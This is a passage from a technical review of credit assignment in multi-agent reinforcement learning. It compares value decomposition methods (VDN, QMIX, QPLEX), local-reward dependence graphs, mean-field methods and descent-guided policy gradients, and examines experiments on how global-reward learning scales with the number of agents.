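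If G is not a sum of per-agent terms, VDN can explain only part of the other agents' influence. In the majority vote among 101 agents that vote at random, the best such sum explains about 64% of the variance in G, and the rest still acts as noise. With VDN, an agent needs roughly 330 rounds instead of 630 to learn to vote for 1.

### Payoffs that no sum can rank

Extra data doesn't help when the payoffs themselves don't fit a sum. The Stag Hunt with a shared reward is one such case.

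| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter 1: stag | 8 | 3 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 3 | 4 |

Hunter 2 should hunt stag when hunter 1 hunts stag, and hare when hunter 1 hunts hare. For a sum of the hunters' values to reflect this, hunter 2's value for stag would have to be higher than its value for hare in the first case and lower in the second. Hunter 2 has only one value for each action, whatever hunter 1 does, so no sum can rank all four outcomes correctly.

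If both hunters choose stag or hare with equal probability, the best sum predicts 6.5 for two stag hunters, 4.5 for a split and 2.5 for two hare hunters. It wrongly ranks the split above hunting hare together, but still leads both hunters to choose stag. If each hunts stag less than a sixth of the time, the best sum gives hare the higher value, so both choose hare and get a reward of 4 instead of 8.

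VDN's values can also diverge to infinity. Wang and colleagues constructed a task with two agents, two states and two actions in which this happens if the data come from random behaviour and the discount factor is above 0.8. Training on data from the agents' own nearly greedy behaviour kept the values stable.

Rashid and colleagues' QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which combines the agents' values into the group's value more flexibly. The network's weights can't be negative, so the group's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore still choose the action with its own highest value. A second network sets the weights according to the true state of the environment, so an agent's value can count for more in one state than in another.

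In the game with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 8, QMIX learned all four correctly. The first agent could choose between this game and another state where the reward was always 7. With VDN, the learned total for the game's best joint action was only 6.51, so the agents chose the other state and received 7, whereas agents trained with QMIX received 8.

In StarCraft II battles with teams of three to nine units, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX performed best of the methods they compared, though VDN matched it with eight marines. QMIX's lead was largest with two mixed teams, one of eight units and one of nine, where VDN did worse than a simple rule that attacks the nearest enemy. Tests on mixed teams showed that QMIX needed both non-linear mixing and state information.

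QMIX still can't represent the Stag Hunt. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the mixing network ranks an agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agents do. If the hunters choose at random, the closest fit QMIX can produce predicts 8 for two stag hunters and about 3.3 for the other three outcomes. The fit still favours stag when each hunter chooses stag 10% of the time, but favours hare at 5%. QMIX is therefore more robust than VDN, which already fails just below 17%.

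A similar limit appears in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which tested versions of VDN and QMIX with parameter sharing on systems of four components. Both were optimal when the system needed three or all four components to work, and suboptimal in systems with more redundancy. If one working component is enough, a second repair may be wasted, so the best action for one component depends on what happens to the others.

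*QPLEX* (2020) removes the fixed ranking. Each agent's best action gets a score of zero and its other actions get negative scores. The algorithm multiplies these scores by positive weights that can differ for every joint action, then adds them to the value of the best joint action. In the Stag Hunt, the best joint action is for both hunters to hunt stag, which is worth 8. Suppose hare has a score of −1 for each hunter. If only one hunts hare, a weight of 5 gives 8 − 5 = 3. If both do, a weight of 2 for each gives 8 − 2 − 2 = 4. All the payoffs are correct, and each hunter still picks stag on its own.

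This flexibility adds many unknowns. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions, and each of these could require its own weights. A neural network has to estimate most of these weights from the few joint actions the agents have tried. Wang and colleagues prove that a decomposition as flexible as QPLEX's finds the best policy, but the proof again assumes ample data. They also mention possible limits to how well QPLEX scales. Even a perfect decomposition can't help an agent whose best action depends on something it doesn't observe.

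In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that designers can drop QMIX's restriction without adding anything as complex as QPLEX. An unrestricted mixing network can predict every reward correctly while the agents' own values favor the wrong actions. Hu and colleagues prove that such solutions are unstable if the agents mostly take the actions they currently value most, so learning tends to move away from these solutions. This correction disappears if the agents explore completely at random. They report better results than methods with QMIX's restriction on payoff tables and larger benchmarks. The proof applies to solutions that predict the reward of every joint action without error. A large group is unlikely to reach such a solution because it will never try most joint actions.

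Flexible mixing has had inconsistent results when agents learn only from stored data. Wang and colleagues found that VDN did poorly and QPLEX did well on nine StarCraft II maps. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that non-linear mixing can inflate the values until their size, rather than the differences between actions, dominates the policy updates. It proposes making these updates independent of the values' scale.

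### Larger groups and sub-teams

Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2021), in *VAST*, suspected that combining the values of many agents at once becomes a bottleneck. Their method divides the agents into sub-teams and adds up the values within each one. A mixing method such as QMIX then combines the sub-team totals, so with 80 agents and 20 sub-teams it receives 20 inputs instead of 80. The sub-teams can change at every step, and each agent can still choose its best action alone.

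Each method was run 30 times on tasks of different sizes. In most tests, VAST combined its sub-teams using QTRAN, which is less restrictive than QMIX but only approximately enforces consistency between individual and group choices.

| Task | Smaller group | Larger group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse deliveries | 4 agents: QTRAN alone slightly faster | 16 agents: VAST clearly better |
| Battle between two armies | 20 agents: VAST slightly better | 80 agents: VAST significantly better |
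| Resource allocation | 200 agents: VAST, QMIX and QTRAN equal | 800 agents: VAST clearly better |

Even random sub-teams did better than the best method without sub-teams in the tests with 16 warehouse robots and with 800 resource users, so part of the benefit comes from giving the mixing method fewer inputs. Learned sub-teams did best in all three larger tests. In the battle, the agents used only a few of the 20 possible sub-teams, such as one for units near the enemy and one for units further away.

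Sub-teams can't improve VDN, because a sum of sums is the same as one large sum. Phan and colleagues give this as a reason not to add more layers of sub-teams. The bottleneck they found is therefore in the more complex mixing methods. Their main comparison at the larger sizes included QMIX, QTRAN and independent learners but not ordinary VDN, so it doesn't show whether VDN would have done as well. Sub-teams also don't reduce the number of individual contributions to learn, since each agent still needs its own value.

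The test with 800 agents measures more than credit assignment, because the agents first had to find a region where the global reward G changed. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 9, and G was highest when the total was near 445. Agents that choose at random reach a total of about 3,600, for which the formula gives practically zero reward.

A test in *PairVDN* (2025) also suggests that the mixing network causes problems as agents are added. With 8 agents in the Box Jump task, all methods did about equally well. With 16, QMIX became unstable and independent learning was ineffective, while VDN kept working. PairVDN, which sums values over pairs of agents instead of single agents, matched VDN in episodes of 400 steps and did better over 1,000 steps because the agents stayed together longer.

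In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), QMIX's return fell from 3.25 with two robots to 2.10 with four and 1.45 with six, although the larger teams trained for up to twice as many steps. The warehouse also grew with the team, so the drop may not be due to the number of robots. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that QMIX and QPLEX tended to learn worse policies as agents were added, and did significantly worse than actor-critic methods on several tasks. In the battle simulator *TABX* (2026), QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios, but MAPPO and independent PPO performed well in most.

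Other methods also use groups of agents. *Multiagent Q-learning with Sub-Team Coordination* lets the designer choose how many agents' actions to consider together, with QMIX at one end and QPLEX at the other. *SCoUT* (2026), a method for large populations, trains a critic that predicts one value per group and gives each agent a weighted mixture of these values as its baseline. The critic's output grows with the number of groups instead of the number of agents.

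## Using local structure, population averages and system models

Value decomposition has to infer each agent's contribution from the global reward, so it can't beat Bagnell and Ng's lower bound. A designer can sometimes avoid this limit by using information beyond the global reward, such as a separate reward for each part of the system, the fact that the agents are alike, or a theory of what a well-run system looks like.

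### Dropping rewards that an agent can't affect

Suppose the operator of the delivery fleet logs each robot's deliveries separately, so that G is a sum of known local rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N. If rᵢ is independent of robot j's action, given the situation in which robot j acted, the product of rᵢ and ∇ log πⱼ averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline's does. The designer can therefore drop every such rᵢ from robot j's update without biasing the gradient.

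In the sum example, let each agent's local reward be its own choice. If the designer isn't sure who affects whom and so keeps ten local rewards for each agent, its own and nine others, each agent needs 4 × 9 = 36 rounds, whether the group has 100 agents or 1,000.

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, also use the fact that influence takes time to spread. Their dependence graph has an arrow from agent j to agent i if j can affect i's next state. The meeting time Tⱼᵢ is the number of steps before a chain of arrows leads from j to i. Agent j's update counts agent i's rewards only from that time on:

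Σᵢ Σ γᵗ rᵢ(t), with t starting at Tⱼᵢ

This provably leaves the average gradient unchanged. The amount of noise removed depends on the discount factor γ. With a meeting time of 10 steps, the remaining rewards carry 35% of the original weight if γ is 0.9, but 90% if γ is 0.99.

Le and Ta also derive how many samples are enough to reach a policy that small changes hardly improve. Their method multiplies the number for the ordinary gradient by Γ/N², where Γ is the expected value of γ^T summed over all pairs of agents. The saving ranges from a factor of N when no agent affects another (Γ = N) to nothing when every agent affects every other immediately (Γ = N²). The sample counts for both methods are upper bounds, so the actual saving may differ.

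In the first test, agents had to spread out over a simulated area, and the designers knew the graph. The global reward worked well in small groups and poorly in larger ones, and the graph method's lead over it widened as the number of agents grew. The second test used level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents combine their strength to collect food. Here the algorithm had to learn the graph. The table gives the average score over the middle half of the results.

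| Learning method | Local rewards | Global reward | Learned dependence graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

### When the graph is wrong

An unnecessary arrow keeps a reward that the agent can't affect, which adds noise but no bias. A missing arrow removes a real consequence of the agent's actions, and no amount of data corrects this. Le and Ta bound the resulting error in the gradient by a multiple of

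γεR/(1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward and ε measures how far the true dynamics are from dynamics that fit the assumed graph. The bound is loose for long tasks. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is smaller than the largest possible gradient only if ε is below about 0.003.

Their proof also assumes that an agent's own local state determines which others can affect it next, which is hard to satisfy when agents move. Suppose robot 2 earns 5 if it has an aisle to itself and 3 if robot 1 comes in. If the graph has an arrow only when robot 1 is in the aisle, robot 1 is credited with robot 2's reward of 3 when it enters and with nothing when it stays out. It therefore learns to enter, which lowers G by 2. To prevent this, the graph needs an arrow whenever robot 1 could have entered, even if it stayed out. Le and Ta acknowledge the difficulty and argue that the effect is negligible if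 such intrusions are rare. In practice, they also give the rewards of unconnected agents a small weight instead of dropping them.

The algorithm learns a graph by training two models to predict agent j's action. One uses only j's state, and the other also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the second model's uncertainty is less than 90% of the first's, the algorithm treats j's action as having affected i and draws an arrow between them. This procedure can miss agents that affect others through their position or condition rather than their latest action. In the foraging game, the learned graph did almost as well as a hand-made one that connected nearby agents. It brought no improvement in SMAClite, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles.

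### Tracing influence backwards

An agent can also affect the agents that observe it. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, include this influence in a Bayesian network, which has a node for each agent's state, action and reward at every step and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Tracing the arrows back from agent i's future rewards identifies every agent whose current state or action can affect them. A critic for agent i's rewards can ignore all other agents without losing accuracy. Each agent then learns from the sum of the critics for the agents whose rewards it can affect.

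Syed and Bai bound how much variance this removes, compared with a critic that predicts everyone's rewards. If the two critics are equally accurate, the reduction is at least

m² E[(Σₖ Qₖ)²]

and at most

M² Σₖ εₖ²

The sums run over the agents that are irrelevant to agent i's update. Qₖ is agent k's expected return, εₖ is its largest local advantage, and m and M are the smallest and largest lengths of ∇ log πᵢ.

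As stated, these bounds can contradict each other. Suppose one irrelevant agent receives −10 whatever it does. Its local advantage is zero, so the upper bound is zero, but the lower bound is positive because it includes the −10. Both bounds hold if a baseline first removes the average of the dropped returns. In the sum example, both then equal (N − 1)/16, which is all the excess variance given by Kuba and colleagues' formula.

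Even when each agent is directly connected to only a few others, its critic may have to cover all of them. In a line of agents where each one affects and observes only its left neighbour, effects travel left through the agents' states and right through their reactions to what they see, so every agent eventually affects every other. For such cases, Syed and Bai trace these effects for only a limited number of steps. This introduces an error, but they report that it made learning faster than the exact method in systems with many agents.

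In a test with nine warehouses that shared resources, their method learned faster than MADDPG and two other methods with central critics, with 15 runs per method. The methods with central critics sometimes reached similar rewards, but much later. Nine agents are too few to show how the advantage grows with N.

### Treating the other agents as a crowd

A dependence graph is of little use when every agent affects every other slightly, as on a busy road. If the agents are interchangeable, the designer can use a mean-field method instead, which describes the others by a distribution:

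Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, μ)

Here μ gives the share of agents in each state that take each action. Singh and colleagues' count-based model uses the actual numbers of agents. The mean-field approximation replaces the shares with their expected values, which don't fluctuate from round to round. The algorithm then only has to work out how one typical agent should act given those expected shares.

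If each agent takes an action with probability p, the share of agents that take it has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, this is 0.16 for ten agents and 0.016 for 1,000. When G depends smoothly on the shares, upward and downward fluctuations mostly cancel, and the relative error of the mean-field estimate of the expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For ten drivers who each join the congested road with probability 0.5, the mean-field value of G is 25 and the true average is 22.5, an error of about 10%. For 1,000 drivers, they are 250,000 and 249,750, an error of 0.1%.

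The mean-field error doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows if G is discontinuous at the expected share. For example, in a majority vote among agents who choose at random, the expected share is exactly at the threshold, so the mean-field value of G is 0, but the true average stays near one half however many agents vote.

Treating the crowd as fixed also leaves out an agent's own effect on it, and drivers who ignore that effect overcrowd the road. To raise a global reward G, the designer has to adjust one policy for the whole population or use the derivative of G with respect to the shares, as Singh and colleagues do.

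Differences between agents cause errors even in large groups. Suppose half of the fleet's robots carry one parcel and the other half carry two. When half of all the robots are working, the fleet may deliver anything from 0.5 to 1 parcel per robot, depending on which ones are working. The designer can keep a separate distribution for each type, but each distribution then covers fewer agents. With ten types of 100 agents each, the standard deviation of each share is 0.05, compared with 0.016 for all 1,000 agents together. If every agent is different, each type has only one agent and averaging is impossible. Yang and Liu left mean-field methods out of their tests for this reason. They also point out that these methods may settle at a different equilibrium from the actual group's.

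A related method is to observe a random sample of agents instead of all of them. A sample of 100 estimates a population share to within about 0.05, whether the population is 1,000 or a million, so the input to a critic can stay small. But sampling does little to reduce noise in the global reward. In the sum example with 1,000 agents, an agent that sees 100 of the others' choices and subtracts them from G still has the noise of 899 agents, so it needs 3,596 rounds instead of 3,996. Sampling reduces the number of rounds much only if the designer can also calculate a reward for the sampled agents alone, which again requires local rewards.

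### Steering towards a reference state

In some systems, engineers can't say what each agent should do but do know what the whole should look like. For a group of servers, queueing theory recommends loads in proportion to capacity. Yang and Liu's Descent-Guided Policy Gradient, or DG-PG, turns such knowledge into a signal for each agent:

1. The system state x lists the quantities that the agents jointly determine, such as the load on each server.
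2. The reference state x̃ lists the values that the theory recommends under current conditions.
3. The deviation is d = ½‖x − x̃‖².
4. Agent i's influence vector zᵢ describes how its action changes x. Placing a job that needs four processor cores on server 3 raises that server's load by 4 and leaves the others alone.
5. The guidance for agent i is the inner product ⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩. If server 3 now has a load of 20 and should have 15, this is 5 × 4 = 20. On a server with a load of 10 that should also have 15, it would be −20.
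6. The agent's update combines the global return R with the guidance:

[(1 − α)R − α⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩] ∇ log πᵢ

The weight α is between 0 and 1. The second term makes an agent less likely to choose overloaded servers and more likely to choose underused ones.

This guidance is almost a difference reward. Removing agent i's job from the record would lower the deviation by ⟨x − x̃, zᵢ⟩ − ½‖zᵢ‖². The job is the same size on every server, so the last term is constant. The guidance therefore gives the agent the same incentive as a wonderful life utility calculated for the deviation instead of for G. The loads on the servers it didn't choose cancel out.

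### Does the variance stop growing?

Yang and Liu claim that DG-PG reduces the variance of each agent's gradient from O(N), meaning growth in proportion to N, to O(1), meaning no growth. They assume that each quantity in x changes by a limited amount per step however many agents there are, that the reference doesn't depend on the agents' policies, and that moving towards the reference always raises the expected return. The variance of the combined gradient is

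(1 − α)²V_R + α²V_D − 2α(1 − α)ρ√(V_R V_D)

V_R is the variance of the part that uses the global return, V_D is the variance of the guidance part, and ρ is the correlation between the two parts. Under the assumptions, ρ is negative, so the last term increases the total.

V_R still grows with N, and so does the total for any fixed α below 1. The O(1) claim applies to the lowest variance over all α, and the best α approaches 1 as agents are added. To keep the first term constant, 1 − α must shrink in proportion to 1/√N. In a large group, the variance stays low because the agents learn almost entirely from the guidance.

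Yang and Liu measured both variances in a game where N agents each pick one of N resources and the group is penalised for overloading them. As the number of agents rose from 5 to 1,500, V_R grew from 8.9 to about 5,700, while V_D levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onward. They didn't measure the variance of the combined gradient, but by the formula it would be at least 59 with 1,500 agents at α = 0.9, the value they used in their large experiments. The global return accounts for 57 of that. The total is about a hundredth of V_R, but it still grows with the number of agents. Reducing the global part to 2 would take an α of about 0.98.

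The game doesn't show an advantage over ordinary difference rewards. As in the bar problem, a designer could calculate those rewards exactly from the load and capacity of the resource each agent picked, without using a reference state.

Yang and Liu also derive an upper limit on training time, which rises in proportion to N although they describe it as independent of N. The limit contains both the variance and the factor 1/(1 − α)². If α is fixed, the variance grows with N, and if α approaches 1 fast enough to prevent that, the factor grows with N instead. Training may still be much faster than the limit, because the proof leaves out the progress that the guidance produces.

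The guidance is safe to rely on only if the reference is right. Suppose a single quantity x should be 10, the reference is 12, and the return and the deviation are equally steep. With α = 0.9, the combined gradient is zero at 11.8. Yang and Liu prove that guidance doesn't move the points where learning stops, but their third assumption excludes this example. Between 10 and 12, a step towards the reference lowers the return. For the server task, they prove that moving towards the reference evens out the load, and assume that this also improves the return.

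### Up to 1,500 servers and generators

In the cloud-scheduling task, N agents assigned incoming jobs to N servers of up to 12 types. The shared reward penalised queues and energy use, so scores closer to zero are better. Yang and Liu compared DG-PG with MAPPO and independent PPO in small groups, using simple linear models for all three. DG-PG trained for 200 episodes and the other two methods for 500.

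| Agents | DG-PG | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

The widening gap fits the dilution explanation, but DG-PG also had information about good server loads that the other methods lacked. Yang and Liu used linear models because MAPPO and independent PPO had failed to learn competitive policies with neural networks in about 20 runs with two or five agents. Dilution can hardly be the main reason for failure with two agents, and Yang and Liu also blame the varied servers and the changing workload. They left both methods out of the larger tests, saying that neither converges at that scale, but all the failed runs they describe had only two or five agents.

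For the larger tests, DG-PG used neural networks. In the second task, power dispatch, each agent controlled a generator, and the group had to match fluctuating demand at low cost. The reference was the cheapest way to meet the current demand. The table compares DG-PG with Best-Fit, a central rule that puts each job on the fullest server with enough room, and with two generator controllers: a central greedy controller and automatic generation control (AGC), the standard method in power grids.

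| Agents | Cloud: DG-PG | Cloud: Best-Fit | Power: DG-PG | Power: greedy | Power: AGC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −13.19 | −12.15 | −13.99 | −19.66 | −18.53 |
| 100 | −10.84 | −10.77 | −16.30 | −18.02 | −18.37 |
| 200 | −10.51 | −10.58 | −14.72 | −17.70 | −18.36 |
| 1,500 | −10.41 | −10.66 | −13.83 | −18.15 | −18.49 |

With 1,500 agents, DG-PG's penalty was about 2% lower than Best-Fit's and 24% lower than the greedy controller's. DG-PG came within 10% of its final training reward after an average of 6.3 episodes in the cloud task and 7.7 in the power task, about as quickly as with ten agents. The 1,500-server run reached this point in about 35 minutes on a laptop.

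These results show that DG-PG can train large groups, but they don't show how much the guidance contributes. All the agents shared one policy network, which can by itself keep the number of rounds from growing with N. An episode with more agents also produces more data. No test with more than ten agents included the same method without guidance, and none included a simple rule that steers directly towards the reference. In a test with 50 agents, Yang and Liu found that a higher α sped up early learning, while a lower one gave a slightly better final result (−8.75 for α = 0.2 and −9.04 for α = 0.8). They therefore reduced α from 0.9 to 0.2 during training for groups of up to 50 servers.

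### What the designer has to know

| Method | Knowledge needed | Effect of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence graph | Local rewards that add up to G, and who can affect whom | A missing arrow biases the gradient; an extra one adds noise |
| Mean-field method | Which agents are interchangeable, and how G depends on their shares | Ignored differences cause errors that don't shrink with N |
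| Sampling a subset | That a random sample represents the population | Rare but important agents may be missing from the sample |
| DG-PG | A reference state, and how each action changes the system | A wrong reference pulls the agents towards a worse outcome |

A designer with a simulator can test the first two kinds of knowledge directly. When one agent's action changes, the rewards dropped from its update should stay the same, and when two interchangeable agents are swapped, G should stay the same. A reference state is harder to test, because the return from moving towards it also depends on the agents' later actions, and their policies change during training.

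## Experiments with global reward in large populations

Like Yang and Liu, other researchers expect methods that use only the global reward to fail in large groups. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the credit for each agent's actions becomes diluted as the number of agents increases. Le and Ta consider local rewards more suitable for large groups. However, *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites earlier studies of StarCraft battles in which agents trained with independent PPO on the team reward alone matched methods with counterfactual baselines or value decomposition.

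When agents with a global reward fail in an experiment, it can be hard to tell whether dilution is the reason, because other things usually change too when a designer adds agents.

### Separating dilution from other effects of scale

Larger groups can do worse for at least four other reasons. Exploration is harder if success requires several agents to act together. If each agent observes all its teammates, its network has more inputs to process. More teammates change their policies at the same time, so each agent's learning target changes more. And designers often enlarge the task along with the team, for example by giving more robots a bigger warehouse.

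The most direct test for dilution is to change only the reward, as the bar experiment did. If agents with a difference reward succeed at a population size where agents with the global reward fail, the task can't be too hard to explore and the observations can't be too large. But a difference reward also cancels changes in G that come from teammates learning, so this test doesn't distinguish between noise and moving targets as causes of the failure.

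Freezing the other agents' policies separates the effect of their learning from the effect of noise in the global reward. The remaining agent then has a fixed target, but the noise persists until the others also stop exploring.

Experimenters can also increase the batch size in proportion to N − 1 to test whether noise is the only problem. If it is, agents in a larger group should need no more updates than agents in a smaller one. If they still do worse, there is another problem besides noise. An improvement is harder to interpret, because a larger batch also gives the agents more chances to come across a rare success.

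Yang and Liu instead measured the noise itself, for up to 1,500 agents, by comparing many gradient estimates for the same policies. Their measurements show how noisy the updates are, but not whether the noise prevents learning.

A designer can also avoid most of these complications by copying a small task, as in the city with 100 congested roads. Each driver there faces the same decision as on a single road, and only the reward covers the whole city, so any slower learning must come from noise.

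### Drones and traffic signals

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* comes close to replacing only the reward. Simulated drones flew between points on a grid to carry out tasks that each took one to five steps, and they had to return to base before their batteries ran out. There were always as many drones as tasks. Each drone had its own Q-network, which shared no parameters with the others and took input about every drone and every task.

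With the shared reward, all drones received the same number at each step. With the individual reward, the drones acted one after another in the simulator, and each received a reward for the work it completed on its turn. For a single step, this individual reward is close to a difference reward.

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* compared individual and shared rewards for teams of drones. On a 5-by-5 grid with two to ten drones, both rewards led to similar success rates, which approached 100% as the density of drones and tasks increased, but the drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps. The paper then increased the grid to 8 by 8 points and the team from 10 drones to 26. The success rate stayed close to 100% with the individual reward and fell sharply with the shared one. On the larger grids, the drones with the shared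 reward often used nearly all the time available for a mission.

The larger grid had 64 points instead of 25, and each drone's input grew from about 50 numbers to about 130. The drones with individual rewards coped with both changes, so neither is enough to explain the failure. Noise is a plausible cause, especially since each drone still took 15% of its actions at random at the end of training, which means about four of the 26 drones acted at random in each step.

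However, the sum example suggests that going from 10 drones to 26 should make learning only about 2.8 times slower. That would cause outright failure only if the training time was barely enough for 10 drones. Training the larger team three times as long would test this. The individual reward also included a bonus for the drone's own remaining battery, so the two rewards differed in the incentives they gave the drones as well as in noise. The experimenters chose the learning settings in tests with four drones and the individual reward, which may have put the shared reward at a disadvantage.

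In traffic-signal control, some designers avoid the global reward from the start. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives each signal a reward that combines its own result with those of others. A weight of 0 on the others makes the signal greedy, and a weight of 1 gives it the global reward and with it the credit assignment problem. *SocialLight* (2023) instead calculates each signal's marginal contribution to traffic in its neighbourhood. These choices reflect a concern about dilution but are not evidence that signals with a global reward would have failed.

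The more recent *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) does use the global reward, training the signals at nine intersections on the sum of their local rewards. All nine use the same policy, which picks one of eight signal phases based on local traffic. In the sum example, nine agents need 32 rounds with separate policies and about seven with a shared one. Dilution is therefore a minor problem at this size, even if different traffic at each intersection reduces the benefit of sharing a policy.

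### Team size in games with mixed motives

In the game Cleanup, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but the apples grow only if some agents clean a river, which earns them nothing. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) divided six PPO agents into teams and gave each agent its team's average reward. It trained each arrangement eight times, for 160 million steps per run. Six agents without teams collected few apples because each left the cleaning to others. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more in total than one team of six, even though only the team of six had a reward based on all six agents' earnings.

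Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, attribute this to two opposing effects of team size. Suppose that visiting one room earns nothing but makes a reward available in another. An agent without teammates gets no reward for the visit. In a team, it gets a share if a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment, which is more likely in a larger team, so the agent learns to visit the first room. But as the team grows, the agent's reward also depends less on its own actions.

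Radke and colleagues measure this dependence as information, defined as how much an agent's action changes the probabilities of its possible returns. In the sum example, an action gives about 1/(2(N − 1)) nats (natural units of information) about G, or about 0.06 for ten agents and 0.0005 for 1,000.

The paper argues that the average information isn't enough to detect a problem, and adds a condition on how much the information varies between actions. In its example, a reward that one action used to earn is spread evenly over all actions, which the paper claims leaves the average information unchanged. But if every action earns the same reward, no action changes the probabilities of the returns, so the average information is zero and does detect the problem.

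Dilution is a weak explanation for the results in Cleanup, which had only six agents. In the sum example, an agent needs 20 rounds in a team of six, 8 in a team of three and 4 in a pair. Cleanup is much harder to learn than the sum, but its agents had 160,000 episodes to average out the noise from their five teammates.

*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) gives a different explanation. Six agents in Cleanup earned 33% more as a group when each put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and the rest on the whole group's than when rewards were fully shared. Four agents picked apples instead of two, which the paper describes as a better division of labour. On this account, the agents with fully shared rewards had settled into a poor equilibrium, and less noise would not necessarily have got them out of it.

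However, putting some weight on an agent's own reward also reduces noise. If the shared part is an average over all six agents, an agent's own reward now counts 2.5 times as much as each teammate's. If agents affected only their own rewards, each would need about a sixth as many rounds. The 33% gain is therefore consistent with both explanations. Training the same six agents with a difference reward would help distinguish between the explanations, because it would remove noise without making the agents more selfish.

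Sharing a reward can also make agents too similar. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) describes earlier experiments in Neural MMO, an environment for large populations, in which team rewards sometimes led all agents to adopt the same strategy. Strong competition entries often added individual rewards to encourage different roles. The paper studies this effect by switching between individual and shared rewards while keeping the learning algorithm fixed, then examining whether the agents' common network still distinguishes their roles. If agents behave better under individual rewards, the cause could be clearer roles, less noise or both.

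### Neural networks as populations

The largest populations that learn from one reward are the neurons or weights of a neural network. Researchers can treat each one as an agent that tries random changes and learns from a single score for the whole network. They use this approach to model learning in the brain and to train hardware that can't easily run backpropagation, the standard training method.

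Backpropagation gives each weight its own signal, much as a difference reward does for an agent, by calculating how the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) describes units trained with its gradient method as in effect optimising a difference reward without calculating it. Comparing the same network trained with backpropagation and with one broadcast score is therefore another way to change only the learning signal.

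Chung (2023), in *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration*, trained networks with 8 to 128 hidden neurons. Each network received 20 bits, four of which specified which of the other 16 to output, and earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each hidden neuron used REINFORCE to adjust its own weights from this reward, in batches of 16 answers. Chung then let the neurons influence each other before they settled on their outputs, so that they no longer explored independently. Learning was much faster with the same reward, but the neurons needed 25 rounds of mutual adjustment for each answer. Networks with independent exploration ended up at a similar level, so the noise from exploring independently mainly slowed learning.

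*Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) keeps the learning rule but changes the reward. Its method, Weight Maximization, rewards each hidden neuron for increasing the size of its outgoing weights, on the assumption that the network gives useful neurons larger weights.

Aenugu (2020), in *Training spiking neural networks for reinforcement learning*, used 200 hidden neurons to balance a pole on a moving cart. All neurons received the same error signal. A fully connected network barely learned, while a network in which each hidden neuron was connected to only one of the two possible actions learned to balance the pole. But the second network also reversed the sign of the error signal for neurons connected to the action it had not chosen, so the test doesn't show whether the connections or the changed signal helped. Averaging the decisions of up to 20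 networks also sped up learning.

### A million weights and one signal

Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) measured noise and learning speed in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*. They trained networks, the largest with more than a million weights, to recognise items of clothing in images. In each trial, every weight shifted up or down at random by the same small amount. The system then broadcast the resulting change in the network's total error, and each weight multiplied this number by its own shift to estimate its part of the gradient.

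To measure the noise, they kept the weights fixed and averaged the estimates from many trials, which ruled out moving targets. They counted the trials until the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient reached 0.95. A cosine of 1 would mean that both pointed in the same direction. For N weights and T trials, the cosine is approximately

1/√(1 + (N − 1)/T)

It reaches 0.95 after about 9.3(N − 1) trials, or more than nine million for a million weights. In the simulations, the number of trials grew in proportion to the number of weights, as the theory of dilution predicts.

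Oripov and colleagues changed the weights after every trial, when the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only about 0.001 for a million weights. Even so, the time to reach 80% accuracy varied by less than a factor of ten across networks that differed in size by a factor of more than 1,000. In one test that continued past 80%, the network reached 91.6%, the same as with backpropagation, but took many more steps. Averaging more trials before each change reduced the number of changes but made training slower overall.

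Oripov and colleagues relate this to the finding that in very wide networks, training only the last layer can be enough for high accuracy. A larger network has more ways to solve the task, so most of its weights don't have to be exactly right. In the sum example, by contrast, every new agent adds another choice that the group has to get right. The step-size argument for policy gradients also supports this explanation. Noise does harm by making agents overshoot, but overshooting in a redundant weight hardly affects the error, so a network can gain many noisy weights without learning much more slowly.

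Task difficulty mattered more. Training took much longer when the networks had to distinguish ten kinds of clothing instead of two, although the gradient estimates were no noisier. An experimenter who increased both the network size and the number of classes, and measured only training time, could have mistaken this slowdown for dilution.

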